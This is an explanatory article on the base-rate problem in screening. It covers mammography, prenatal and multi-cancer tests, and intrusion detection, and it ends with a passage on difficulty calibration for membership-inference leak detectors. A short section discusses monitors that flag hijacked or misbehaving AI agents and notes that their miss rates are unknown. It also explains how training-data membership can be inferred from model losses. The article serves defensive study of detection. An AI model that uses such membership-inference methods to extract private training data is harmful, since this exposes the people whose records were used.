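# Rare targets and false alarms: whether calibrating scores by item difficulty makes leak detectors and AI monitors reliable

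## Why a rare target makes most alarms false

When a condition is rare, most of a screening test's positive results can be wrong even if the test seldom errs on any one case. This base-rate problem affects every screening test, including cancer screening and searches of network logs for break-ins. Two newer kinds of test have the same problem: leak detectors, which estimate whether a given text or record was in an AI model's training data, and monitors, which check AI systems at work for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. One proposed remedy is difficulty calibration, which compares each item's score with the score that would be normal for that item.

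### A screening programme in counts

In a Swedish trial of mammography, which is X-ray screening for breast cancer, radiologists used an AI system to help read the images of half the women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening the 53,043 women in that half led to 1,110 recalls for further examination and found 338 cancers. The other 772 recalls were false alarms. Over two years of follow-up, doctors diagnosed 82 more cancers that the screening had not caught, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Some of those tumours may have appeared only after the screening, but counting them all as misses completes the table.

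| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Not recalled | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Prevalence (π), or the base rate, is the share of screened items that belong to the class the test looks for, here 420 of 53,043, or 0.8%. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real targets that the test flags, here 338 of 420, or 80.5%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-targets that the test flags, here 772 of 52,623, or 1.5%. Medical researchers usually report its complement, specificity. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a specificity of 98.5%. The positive predictive value (PPV), which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged items that are real targets, here 338 of 1,110, or 30%.

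So a procedure that clears 98.5% of healthy women is still wrong in seven recalls out of ten, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 125 to 1, which means the 1.5% of healthy women who are recalled outnumber the women with cancer who are recalled.

The likelihood ratio of a positive result, TPR divided by FPR, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that the target is present. Here it is about 55. Before screening, the odds that a woman had cancer were 1 to 125. A recall raises them to roughly 1 to 2.3, so even evidence this strong leaves cancer less likely than not.

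### The formula and what it demands

The general rule follows from the same counting. Out of N screened items, πN are targets, and the test flags a share TPR of them. The other (1−π)N are not targets, and the test flags a share FPR of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a yes-or-no test. Dividing true flags by false flags instead gives the odds form, which is easier to do in one's head:

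posterior odds = prior odds × TPR/FPR,

where the prior odds are π/(1−π) and the posterior odds are PPV/(1−PPV). The table below applies the formula to a test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, for 100,000 screened items.

| Prevalence | Targets | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
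| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly everything on the list is already a non-target, but the number of true flags falls. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an example from Germany's public health institute, which calculated how likely a positive rapid coronavirus test was to be correct (its PPV) at different stages of an epidemic. With sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 98%, the PPV was 81.6% when one person in ten carried the virus and 2.0% when five in 10,000 did.

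A designer usually needs to run the calculation backwards, from the PPV that users want to the FPR that would deliver it:

FPR = TPR · π/(1−π) · (1−PPV)/PPV.

At a prevalence of 0.01% and a TPR of 90%, a PPV of 50% requires an FPR of about 0.009%, or nine false flags per 100,000 non-targets. A PPV of 90% allows only one per 100,000. Raising the TPR helps far less than lowering the FPR. For the test in the table, a perfect TPR would raise the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100, whereas cutting the FPR to a tenth would raise it to 900.

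Both directions of the calculation use a fixed FPR, but a test's FPR stays fixed only while the mix of non-targets stays the same. The FPR is an average over harmless items, and some of these, called hard negatives, closely resemble targets. The same test has a higher FPR in a population with a larger share of hard negatives. A better score can help by separating hard negatives from targets, but it can't change how rare the target is, so difficulty calibration can improve the PPV only by improving the likelihood ratio.

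### Measures and intuitions that hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless when the target is rare. The Swedish screening gave the right verdict for 98.4% of the women, but never recalling anyone would have been right for 99.2% and found no cancer. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem but also hides the false alarms, since for the test in the table above it is 94.5% in every row. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on computer-aided detection of early cancer in the gullet, warns that a low but non-negligible FPR can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms in use.

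Most detectors produce a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more non-targets. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it, AUROC, is the standard summary in machine learning. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn target scores higher than a randomly drawn non-target, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Because each axis is a rate within one class, the curve is the same whether targets make up half the population or a millionth of it. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets, but it also means the curve alone can't show how many alarms will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives an example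 in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of sessions.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. At a prevalence of 0.01%, an operator who needs a PPV of 50% can only use thresholds with an FPR below about 0.009%, less than a ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. A detector that recognises a fifth of all targets with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUROC of 0.6. A second detector, whose scores are slightly higher for every target, can also have an AUROC of 0.6. At a strict threshold, all of the first detector's alarms are real, while almost all of the second's are false.

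People do not correct for this intuitively, and medical training helps less than one might hope. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them physicians, for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does. The respondents seem to have mistaken the specificity for the PPV. Neglecting prevalence like this is called the base-rate fallacy.

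In the survey's clinical cases, the practitioners had to estimate the prevalence themselves, and they made a different mistake by setting it too high. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, they put the chance of breast cancer at 5% before any test, when the evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram they put it at 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. (The Swedish figure of 30% is higher because both the prevalence and the likelihood ratio were higher.) Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the overestimation after testing to these inflated initial estimates. This is a concern for anyone who runs a detector on AI systems, where the prevalence is usually a guess.

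Presenting the problem in counts helps somewhat, though most students in one randomised trial still got it wrong. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2% of medical and psychology students worked out the PPV correctly from counts, compared with 21.6% from odds and likelihood ratios.

### Intrusion detection and the tolerable alarm

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument into computer security. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen machines that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The prevalence is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every break-in would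 need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same FPR, the share of real alarms would fall to 58%, so the detection rate matters far less than the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the site's one security officer could work through 100 false alarms a day. With the log divided into 100,000 events of ten records each, that would permit an FPR of 1 in 1,000. Only about 2% of the alarms would then be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to have stopped caring by that point. He concluded that such systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, and only secondarily by how well they recognise attacks. By this standard, the published detectors that flagged anything unusual had FPRs at least ten times too high. The best detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but the test results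 might not carry over to live networks.

Axelsson acknowledges that the frequencies were assumptions, and the choice of what to count was one too. If the detector gave one verdict per user per day, and each break-in touched one of the site's two dozen users, the prevalence would be about 8% instead of 0.002%. The FPR would also rise, because a whole day offers more occasions for a false alarm than ten log records do. A prevalence or FPR therefore means little unless the reader knows the unit being counted. Anyone who monitors an AI system must also choose a unit, such as single actions or whole sessions.

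How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on the PPV, because it determines whether people keep taking alarms seriously. No experiments on this existed for intrusion detection, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its signals are false. If so, a low PPV does harm even when there are few enough alarms to check one by one.

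The number of alerts matters separately from the PPV. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.009%, run over a million conversations of which 100 are targets, yields about 180 alerts, half of them real, which a small team can read. Over a billion conversations with the same prevalence, it yields about 180,000 alerts, too many for that team to read, even though the PPV is the same.

Whether a flag is worth acting on also depends on the benefit of catching a target, B, and the harm of a false alarm, C. Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average when PPV·B exceeds (1−PPV)·C, or equivalently when the posterior odds exceed C/B. In the bottom row of the table above, those odds are 1 to 111, so acting on every flag makes sense only if the benefit of a catch is more than 111 times the harm of a false alarm. A ratio that high can be reasonable. Scientific American's *The paradoxical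 math of false alarms* notes that most fire alarms are false and that people tolerate them because the inconvenience is small and a fire may be deadly. It also reports that police in Cardiff scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans in 2017. Their software flagged 2,470 people as possible suspects, 2,297 of them wrongly. The FPR was only about 1.4%, but each error exposed an innocent person to police attention.

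C also doesn't stay constant as alarms accumulate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists alarm fatigue among the harms of false positives, because overloaded staff start to overlook real cases too. Past a certain volume, false alarms lower the TPR of the whole system, including its staff.

### Monitors, leak detectors and two kinds of calibration

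A monitor is a classifier or language model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags some of them for blocking or review, much as an intrusion detector does. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested read the record of an AI agent's finished session, including the software tools it called and in some cases what they returned, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. One OpenAI monitor reads agents' reasoning as well as their tool use and shows people only the interactions that look problematic. According to IT Brief UK, the company cannot yet measure with confidence how many problems this monitor misses in real traffic. Without that number, two of the three inputs to the PPV formula, the TPR and the prevalence, are unknown. Other monitors search ordinary conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes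 using reasoning models to find unanticipated misbehaviour from users' responses to it.

A leak detector tests whether a model's training data contained a given item, such as a patient's record or a question from a benchmark (an exam for AI models, which loses its value if the model has seen the questions). Researchers call this task membership inference and call the items in the training data members. Detectors usually rely on the fact that a model predicts text it trained on better than new text. But a model also does well on easy text it never saw, such as a standard copyright notice, so a detector that uses one threshold for all items tends to flag easy non-members and miss hard members. An item's difficulty is how badly a typical model that never saw it does on it. Difficulty calibration adjusts the item's score for this, often using reference models trained on similar data.

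"Calibration" more often refers to a different operation, probability calibration, which rescales a detector's scores so that they can serve as probabilities. About 80% of the items with a score of 80%, for example, should be targets. The rescaling normally keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change the ROC curve or improve the trade-off between catches and false alarms. It also holds only for the prevalence of targets in the data used to calibrate the scores. If half the items in that data were targets, the prior odds were even. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 4. In a population where 1% are targets, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence yields odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

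A detector can have well-calibrated probabilities and still raise many false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images, one of which combines several models. The combined detector had about a third of the other's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. But if 1% of images were AI-generated, only 13% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the other's, because its false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

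Difficulty calibration reorders the items. An easy text that the model predicts well moves down the list, and a hard text that it predicts unexpectedly well moves up. If the correction is sound, members replace non-members near the top, and the FPR falls at a given TPR. Doctors make the same type of correction in medical screening when they compare a patient's result with what is normal for their age.

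## How medical screening adjusts scores and confirms positives

Doctors have corrected screening scores in this way since the late 1970s, when they began testing pregnant women's blood for signs of spina bifida, a defect in which the fetus's spine fails to close. They measured alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), which the fetal liver makes. More of it reaches the mother's blood when the spine is open. But the level also doubles about every four weeks during the second trimester of a healthy pregnancy, so a single cut-off would tend to flag the women who were furthest along.

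### Multiples of the median

*Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers* (Cuckle, 2014) describes how laboratories adjust for the length of the pregnancy. They divide each woman's reading by the median reading in unaffected pregnancies of the same length, and call the result a multiple of the median, or MoM. If the median is 30 units at 16 weeks and 60 units at 20 weeks, a reading of 75 is 2.5 MoM at 16 weeks, which is suspicious, but only 1.25 MoM at 20 weeks, which is ordinary.

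A British study of nearly 300 affected and almost 20,000 unaffected pregnancies found that AFP at 16 to 18 weeks averaged 3.8 MoM in pregnancies with open spina bifida. A cut-off of 2.5 MoM caught 76% of those cases and flagged 3% of unaffected pregnancies. Where 4 pregnancies in 1,000 had a defect of this kind, about one in ten positive results was a true positive.

Laboratories now also divide the MoM by the value expected for the woman's weight, because the same amount of AFP is more dilute in a heavier woman. Assays also became more precise, and ultrasound dated pregnancies more accurately. Cuckle estimates from a statistical model that screening detects 85% of open spina bifida cases at an FPR of 1.4%, which raises the likelihood ratio from about 25 to about 60. Several changes contributed to that gain, so it can't be credited to the weight correction alone.

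Part of it came from an error in estimating fetal age that happens to help. Fetuses with spina bifida have small heads at this stage, so a scan that estimates age from head width makes them look about two weeks younger than they are. The laboratory then divides by a median that is too low, which raises the MoM. The target condition can therefore distort the reference value as well as the score. If spina bifida made the head larger instead, the same procedure would make cases harder to detect.

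Twins were harder to correct for. Two healthy fetuses produce about twice the median AFP of a single pregnancy (2 MoM), so twin pregnancies made up a large proportion of the false positives. Raising the cut-off for twins to 5 MoM gave them a false-positive rate similar to that of single pregnancies. But in most affected pairs only one twin has the defect, and the normal amount of AFP from the other masks the excess. Screening at the higher cut-off therefore missed more affected pregnancies, and screeners settled on 3.5 MoM as a compromise.

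A MoM is still not a probability. Screening for Down syndrome, which grew out of these methods, adds two steps. The first converts the MoM into a likelihood ratio. The logarithms of the MoMs roughly follow one bell curve in unaffected pregnancies and another in affected ones, and the likelihood ratio is the height of the affected curve at the woman's value divided by the height of the unaffected curve. If the two curves have the same width, this comes to

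LR = exp(d·z − d²/2),

where z is how many standard deviations her value lies above the unaffected average and d is the distance between the two averages, also in standard deviations. For the best single marker in Cuckle's comparison, the thickness of a fluid-filled space at the back of the fetus's neck, d is about 2 at 11 weeks. A measurement 1.5 standard deviations above average then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and an exactly average one has a likelihood ratio of 0.14.

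The second step multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which depend mainly on the mother's age. The odds of Down syndrome are about 1 to 1,400 for a woman of 25 and 1 to 100 for a woman of 40. If both have the measurement with a ratio of 2.7, their odds become about 1 to 500 and 1 to 37. With a cut-off of 1 in 250, only the older woman screens positive. If her measurement had been average, her odds would have fallen to about 1 to 740 and she would have screened negative, even though her age alone put her above the cut-off.

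The length of the pregnancy changes the marker but carries almost no information about whether the fetus has Down syndrome, so dividing it out loses little. The mother's age carries a lot of information about this, so the calculation keeps it as the prior.

Cuckle's model predicts the following performance at a cut-off of 1 in 250. The likelihood ratios follow from the other columns.

| Test | Measurements | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
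|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Two blood markers, second trimester | 62% | 5.2% | 12 | 1 in 64 |
| Quad | Four blood markers, second trimester | 68% | 4.2% | 16 | 1 in 47 |
| Combined | Two blood markers and the neck scan, first trimester | 81% | 2.4% | 34 | 1 in 23 |
| Contingent | Combined test, then the Quad markers for borderline results | 88% | 1.6% | 55 | 1 in 15 |

All four tests use adjusted markers, so the improvement down the table comes from more and better measurements. Cuckle trusts the modelled detection rates more than those observed in large trials, because some affected pregnancies that screen negative end in miscarriage and researchers never learn of them, which makes the observed rates too high.

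The contingent test multiplies the odds by about as much as the Swedish mammography screening did, but 14 of every 15 positives are false because Down syndrome is rare. The table implies that it occurs in only about one pregnancy in 750.

### Prenatal DNA tests and rare deletions

A newer kind of test examines fragments of DNA in the mother's blood, some of which come from the pregnancy. Most versions count what share of the fragments belongs to chromosome 21, because a fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of that chromosome instead of two. The laboratory then compares the share with what it would expect in an unaffected pregnancy:

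z = (observed share − average share in unaffected pregnancies) / standard deviation in unaffected pregnancies.

Suppose chromosome 21 normally supplies 1.300% of the fragments, with a standard deviation of 0.013 percentage points. If 10% of the DNA is fetal, a third copy of the chromosome in the fetus raises that share by a twentieth, to 1.365%, and z is 5. If only 4% is fetal, the share rises to 1.326% and z is 2, below the commonly used cut-off of 3. Comparing samples with unaffected pregnancies keeps the FPR steady, but the TPR still depends on what fraction of the DNA is fetal. Cuckle suggests also adjusting for this fraction, the number of fragments counted and the mother's weight.

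Even without those adjustments, the test performs very well. Cuckle cites seven studies of high-risk pregnancies with a combined detection rate of 99.3% and an FPR below 0.16%, which gives a likelihood ratio above 600. Companies then extended the method to microdeletions, conditions in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing. In a safety warning, *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported a PPV of about 90% for Down syndrome but between 2% and 30% for microdeletions, depending on the condition. The agency knew of people who had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone.

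The FDA's warning gave a PPV of about 30% for the best-studied microdeletion, the 22q11.2 deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. Results have since improved. *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines* cites a prospective study of 18,289 pregnancies with a sensitivity of 83.3%, a specificity of 99.9% and a PPV of up to 52.6%. The deletion occurs in an estimated 1 fetus in 992, according to *Cross-Sectional Survey of Obstetrical Providers’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Use*. Together, these figures give a calculated PPV of 46%. But a specificity that rounds to 99.9% could be anywhere from 99.85% to 99.95%, which would give a PPV between 36% and 63%, so one decimal place is too few for a target this rare. For a deletion that occurs in 1 fetus in 20,000, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of only 4%.

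The standard conditions also differ from one another. *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification* reports on a test that gave results for 2,689 pregnancies. Its FPR was 0.3% for Down syndrome and 0.2% for trisomy 18, a rarer condition caused by an extra chromosome 18. Follow-up confirmed 14 of the 23 positives for Down syndrome but only 1 of the 7 for trisomy 18. These counts are too small for a precise PPV, but the difference is in the direction we would expect, since trisomy 18 is rarer.

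### Age-specific cut-offs for prostate cancer

Prostate cancer screening shows what happens when a test is corrected for age without then accounting for how the prior probability of cancer changes with age. The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate releases into the blood. Cancer raises the level, but so does the benign enlargement common in older men. American doctors long used a single cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre. In 1993 the urologist Joseph Oesterling and colleagues proposed a separate limit for each decade of age, set so that about 95% of healthy men would fall below it. The limits were 2.5 for men in their forties, 3.5 in their fifties, 4.5 in their sixties and 6.5 in their seventies.

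These limits give every age group roughly the same FPR, but prostate cancer also becomes more common with age. Suppose that 2% of men aged 55 and 10% of men aged 75 have a cancer worth finding, and that a reading right at the age-specific limit has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both groups. The probability of cancer at the limit is then about 6% for the younger man and 25% for the older one. A 55-year-old just above his limit gets further tests, while a 75-year-old just below his does not, although the older man is about four times as likely to have cancer.

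Critics objected that the higher limits would miss cancers in older men. Supporters replied that the limits spare many older men a biopsy, and that early detection helps these men less because many prostate cancers grow slowly. A smaller benefit can justify a higher threshold, but that is a judgement about treatment and has nothing to do with which PSA readings are normal.

Practice remains divided. In 2021, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence adopted the same four limits for deciding which men with symptoms to refer to a specialist. The main European screening trial used a single cut-off of 3 at most of its centres. In 2018, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of 70 and over, whatever the cut-off. The same difficulty can arise in any screening system that corrects for a factor that also predicts the target.

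### When a second test confirms the first

Screening programmes follow a positive result with another test, often one too expensive or hazardous to offer to everyone. For Down syndrome this is usually amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle. If the two tests have likelihood ratios LR₁ and LR₂, it is tempting to write

posterior odds after two positives = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂.

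This holds if the tests' errors are independent given whether the person has the disease. Among people with the disease, those the first test flagged must be just as likely as the others to test positive on the second, and the same must be true among people without the disease. The two results will still tend to agree across the whole population, because both respond to the disease.

In the earlier example, a test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% is used at a prevalence of 0.1%. For every 100,000 people, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999. Suppose everyone flagged then takes a second test with the same TPR and FPR. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags 90% of the 90 and 1% of the 999, leaving 81 true positives and 10 false ones. This raises the PPV from 8% to 89%.

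Now suppose that 0.8% of healthy people have a harmless trait that always makes both tests positive. The rest of each test's 1% FPR is random error. The first test again flags 999 healthy people, but 799 of them have the trait and also test positive on the second test. Almost all of the other 200 test negative on the second test.

| | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
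| After a second test with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| After a second test, if the trait causes half the false alarms | 81 | 502 | 14% |
| After a second test, if the trait causes 80% of the false alarms | 81 | 799 | 9% |

In the last row, the second test has a likelihood ratio of 90 on its own but only 1.1 after a positive first test. Evaluating the two tests separately would not reveal this problem. Detecting it requires giving both tests to the same healthy people and counting how often both return a false positive.

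Prenatal DNA tests can share an error with the tests used to confirm them. The DNA they treat as fetal comes mostly from the placenta, and the FDA notes that a test may correctly detect an abnormality that is in the placenta but not in the fetus. Repeating the blood test would probably give the same wrong result. Chorionic villus sampling, one of the two standard confirmatory procedures, can also give that result because it takes cells from the placenta. Amniocentesis is less prone to the error because it samples fluid containing cells shed by the fetus.

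When markers are related but not identical, screeners can model the relationship. Cuckle reports that all the standard Down syndrome markers except the neck scan correlate with one another to some extent. Multiplying a separate ratio for each blood marker would count some of the same evidence twice, so laboratories calculate one ratio from the joint distribution. *First trimester screening for trisomy 21 in gestational week 8-10 by ADAM12-S*, for example, multiplies the age-related risk by one ratio for all the blood markers and another for the neck scan.

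Further evidence can raise or lower that risk. If the fetus's nasal bone is not visible on a scan, the likelihood ratio is 49; if it is visible, the ratio is 0.31. For a woman whose risk was 1 in 500 after earlier tests, the first finding would raise it to about 1 in 11 and the second would lower it to about 1 in 1,600, if the finding is independent of the markers already counted. Cuckle criticises doctors who let a scan overrule the earlier result instead of combining the two.

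### Blood tests for many cancers

The largest recent trial of a new screening test shows that a very low FPR can keep false alarms to about half of all positives. Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns in DNA fragments that suggest any of more than 50 types of cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 and over in England and offered half of them a yearly test for three years. According to GRAIL (2026), 1,801 participants tested positive and doctors found cancer in 937 of them, a PPV of 52.0%. Specificity was 99.55%, which is an FPR of 0.45%. Sensitivity was only 30.7%, so the test missed more than two-thirds of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood draw.

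Galleri's likelihood ratio is therefore about 68, not much higher than the 55 for the Swedish mammography screening, which had a PPV of 30%. Most of the difference between the two PPVs comes from prevalence. Based on GRAIL's figures, about 1.5% of the tests were on people with any kind of cancer, whereas 0.8% of the Swedish women had breast cancer. At the Swedish prevalence, Galleri's likelihood ratio would give a PPV of about 35%. A broader target is less rare, but a doctor must then find out which cancer the patient has. Galleri correctly predicted where the cancer began in 92.5% of cases.

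The PPV was higher in the first year, at 58.0%. The first round of any screening programme finds cancers that have built up undetected, while later rounds find mostly new ones, so prevalence falls. Evaluating only the first round can therefore make a yearly test look better than it will be in regular use.

A second study, PATHFINDER 2, tested people in the United States and Canada. In the interim results, 133 of 216 positives were real, a PPV of 61.6% (Patient Care Online, 2025). In the full results, Galleri flagged 287 of more than 35,000 participants, and about 60% of those flagged later received a cancer diagnosis (Mogensen, *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*).

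For the others, a false alarm means further examinations. In an earlier study of the test, *Blood-based tests for multicancer early detection (PATHFINDER)*, 17 of the 57 people with false positives had procedures and one had surgery. Of the 33 people with true positives, 27 had procedures.

A good PPV doesn't establish that screening helps. The NHS-Galleri trial missed its main goal because about as many people were diagnosed with stage 3 or 4 cancer in the tested group as in the control group. Diagnoses at stage 4, the most advanced, were 14% lower in the tested group across a set of 12 cancers. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Some of the extra 237 may be cancers that would have been found later anyway. Others might never have caused harm, but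 they still count as successes in the PPV.

In September 2026 a panel advising the FDA agreed unanimously that Galleri was safe. It voted six to four that the test was effective and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

### The spectrum effect

Sensitivity for all cancers was 40.4% in the interim PATHFINDER 2 results and 30.7% in the English trial. The studies differed in several ways, and one possible reason for the gap is a different mix of cancers. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with who takes it. Most diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined by a blood sugar threshold, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is far more likely to misclassify people near the threshold than people well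 away from it. The error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the threshold.

In a clinic for suspected cases, many people without the disease are hard negatives because they nearly have it. Specificity is higher in the general population, where most people are far from the threshold for disease. But sensitivity is lower, because those who do have the disease tend to have it mildly. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population whose whole distribution shifted up or down relative to a fixed threshold. As prevalence changed, sensitivity and specificity varied by up to 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten.

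Real tests follow the same pattern, though less dramatically. Across 6,909 accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence, sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased. From the lowest-prevalence quarter of studies to the highest, the odds of detecting a true case rose by 47% and the odds of clearing a person without the disease fell by 53%. For a test with an initial sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, those changes would raise sensitivity to about 85%, lower specificity to about 90%, and reduce the likelihood ratio from 16 to about 8.5. Prevalence tends to vary with how severe the disease is and how closely the healthy participants resemble the sick ones, and is probably not itself the cause of these changes.

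On this evidence, a test that moves from a clinic to mass screening often gains specificity, which partly offsets the fall in prevalence. But it can lose specificity if researchers developed it on clear-cut cases and obviously healthy people. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor who wants to test patients with coughs and colds for bacterial infection, which about 10% of them have. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. With those figures, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population, also with 10% prevalence, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make the chance 50%. The doctor used the correct prevalence in both calculations, but the patients in the first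 study were unlike his own.

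## How difficulty calibration works in leak detectors

The simplest leak detector has the same kind of flaw as an unadjusted AFP reading, because its score depends on how easy an item is as well as on whether the model trained on it.

### The loss test

Researchers developed difficulty calibration mostly on image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. A classifier assigns a probability to every category, and its loss on a picture is

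ℓ = −log(p),

where p is the probability it gives the correct category and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 22% gives a loss of 1.50. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training items, so members tend to have lower losses than non-members. The loss test, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, flags an item as a member if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold.

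Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the loss test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a classifier on 25,000 photographs and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The test correctly classified 60% of the photographs as members or non-members, compared with 50% for guessing.

That modest success came almost entirely from recognising non-members. The 1% of photographs with the highest losses were all non-members. The test rates photographs with the lowest losses as most likely to be members, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were. At any FPR below 20%, the test identified no more members than guessing would have. Carlini and colleagues conclude that it is a test for non-membership.

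The photographs with the lowest losses are mostly easy ones, such as a clear side view of an aeroplane. Any competent classifier is almost certain about such a picture, so training on it barely lowers the loss, and members and non-members both end up with very low losses. Training on a blurred or unusual photograph may lower its loss a great deal and still leave it higher than the loss of an easy photograph the model never saw. A very high loss is more informative, because a model seldom does badly on something it trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in tests for language models, most of which are better at ruling membership out than at establishing it.

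### Subtracting the expected score

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed comparing each item's score with the score that a typical model would give it. The tester trains one or more reference models on similar data, using the same procedure as for the model under test (the target model). If s is a score that tends to be higher for members, the calibrated score of an item x is

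s_cal(x) = s(target model, x) − average of s(reference model, x).

For the loss test, s is minus the loss, so the calibrated score is the reference models' average loss minus the target model's loss. The table shows two made-up items.

| | Easy non-member | Hard member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target model | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average loss on the reference models | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| Raw score | −0.05 | −0.40 |
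| Calibrated score | 0.01 | 1.10 |

The raw score ranks the easy non-member above the hard member, so any threshold that catches the member also flags the non-member. The calibrated score corrects the order by comparing the target model with a typical model. The target model gives the easy item's correct category a probability of 95%, but a typical model gives it 94%, so the high probability doesn't suggest that the target model was trained on the item. For the hard item, the target model gives the correct category 67% and a typical model gives it 22%, most likely because the target model was trained on that item.

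Others had already used versions of this idea. In 2019 Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each item its own threshold, halfway between the average loss of models trained on it and that of models not trained on it. Watson and colleagues' method needs only models that did not train on the item, so a tester can prepare them before knowing which items to check. Another version uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. In 2020 researchers looking for text memorised by GPT-2 divided its perplexity on a passage by that of a smaller model.

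The subtraction also has theoretical support. Watson and colleagues show that a threshold on the calibrated loss approximates the best possible test under two assumptions. The first is that training is a random process in which the chance of producing a given model falls exponentially with that model's total loss on the training data. The second is that the tester knows every other item in the training set. Real testers know much less, so the result is a better reason to use this form of score than to expect it to perform well.

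When training reference models takes too much compute, a tester who has the target model's parameters can instead train a copy of the target further on other data. The copy tends to forget the original training items, especially unusual ones, so it can serve as the reference.

### Why the correction must differ between items

An operator with too many false alarms might think of rescaling the scores. But applying the same increasing function g to every score can't help, because

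s(x) > τ exactly when g(s(x)) > g(τ).

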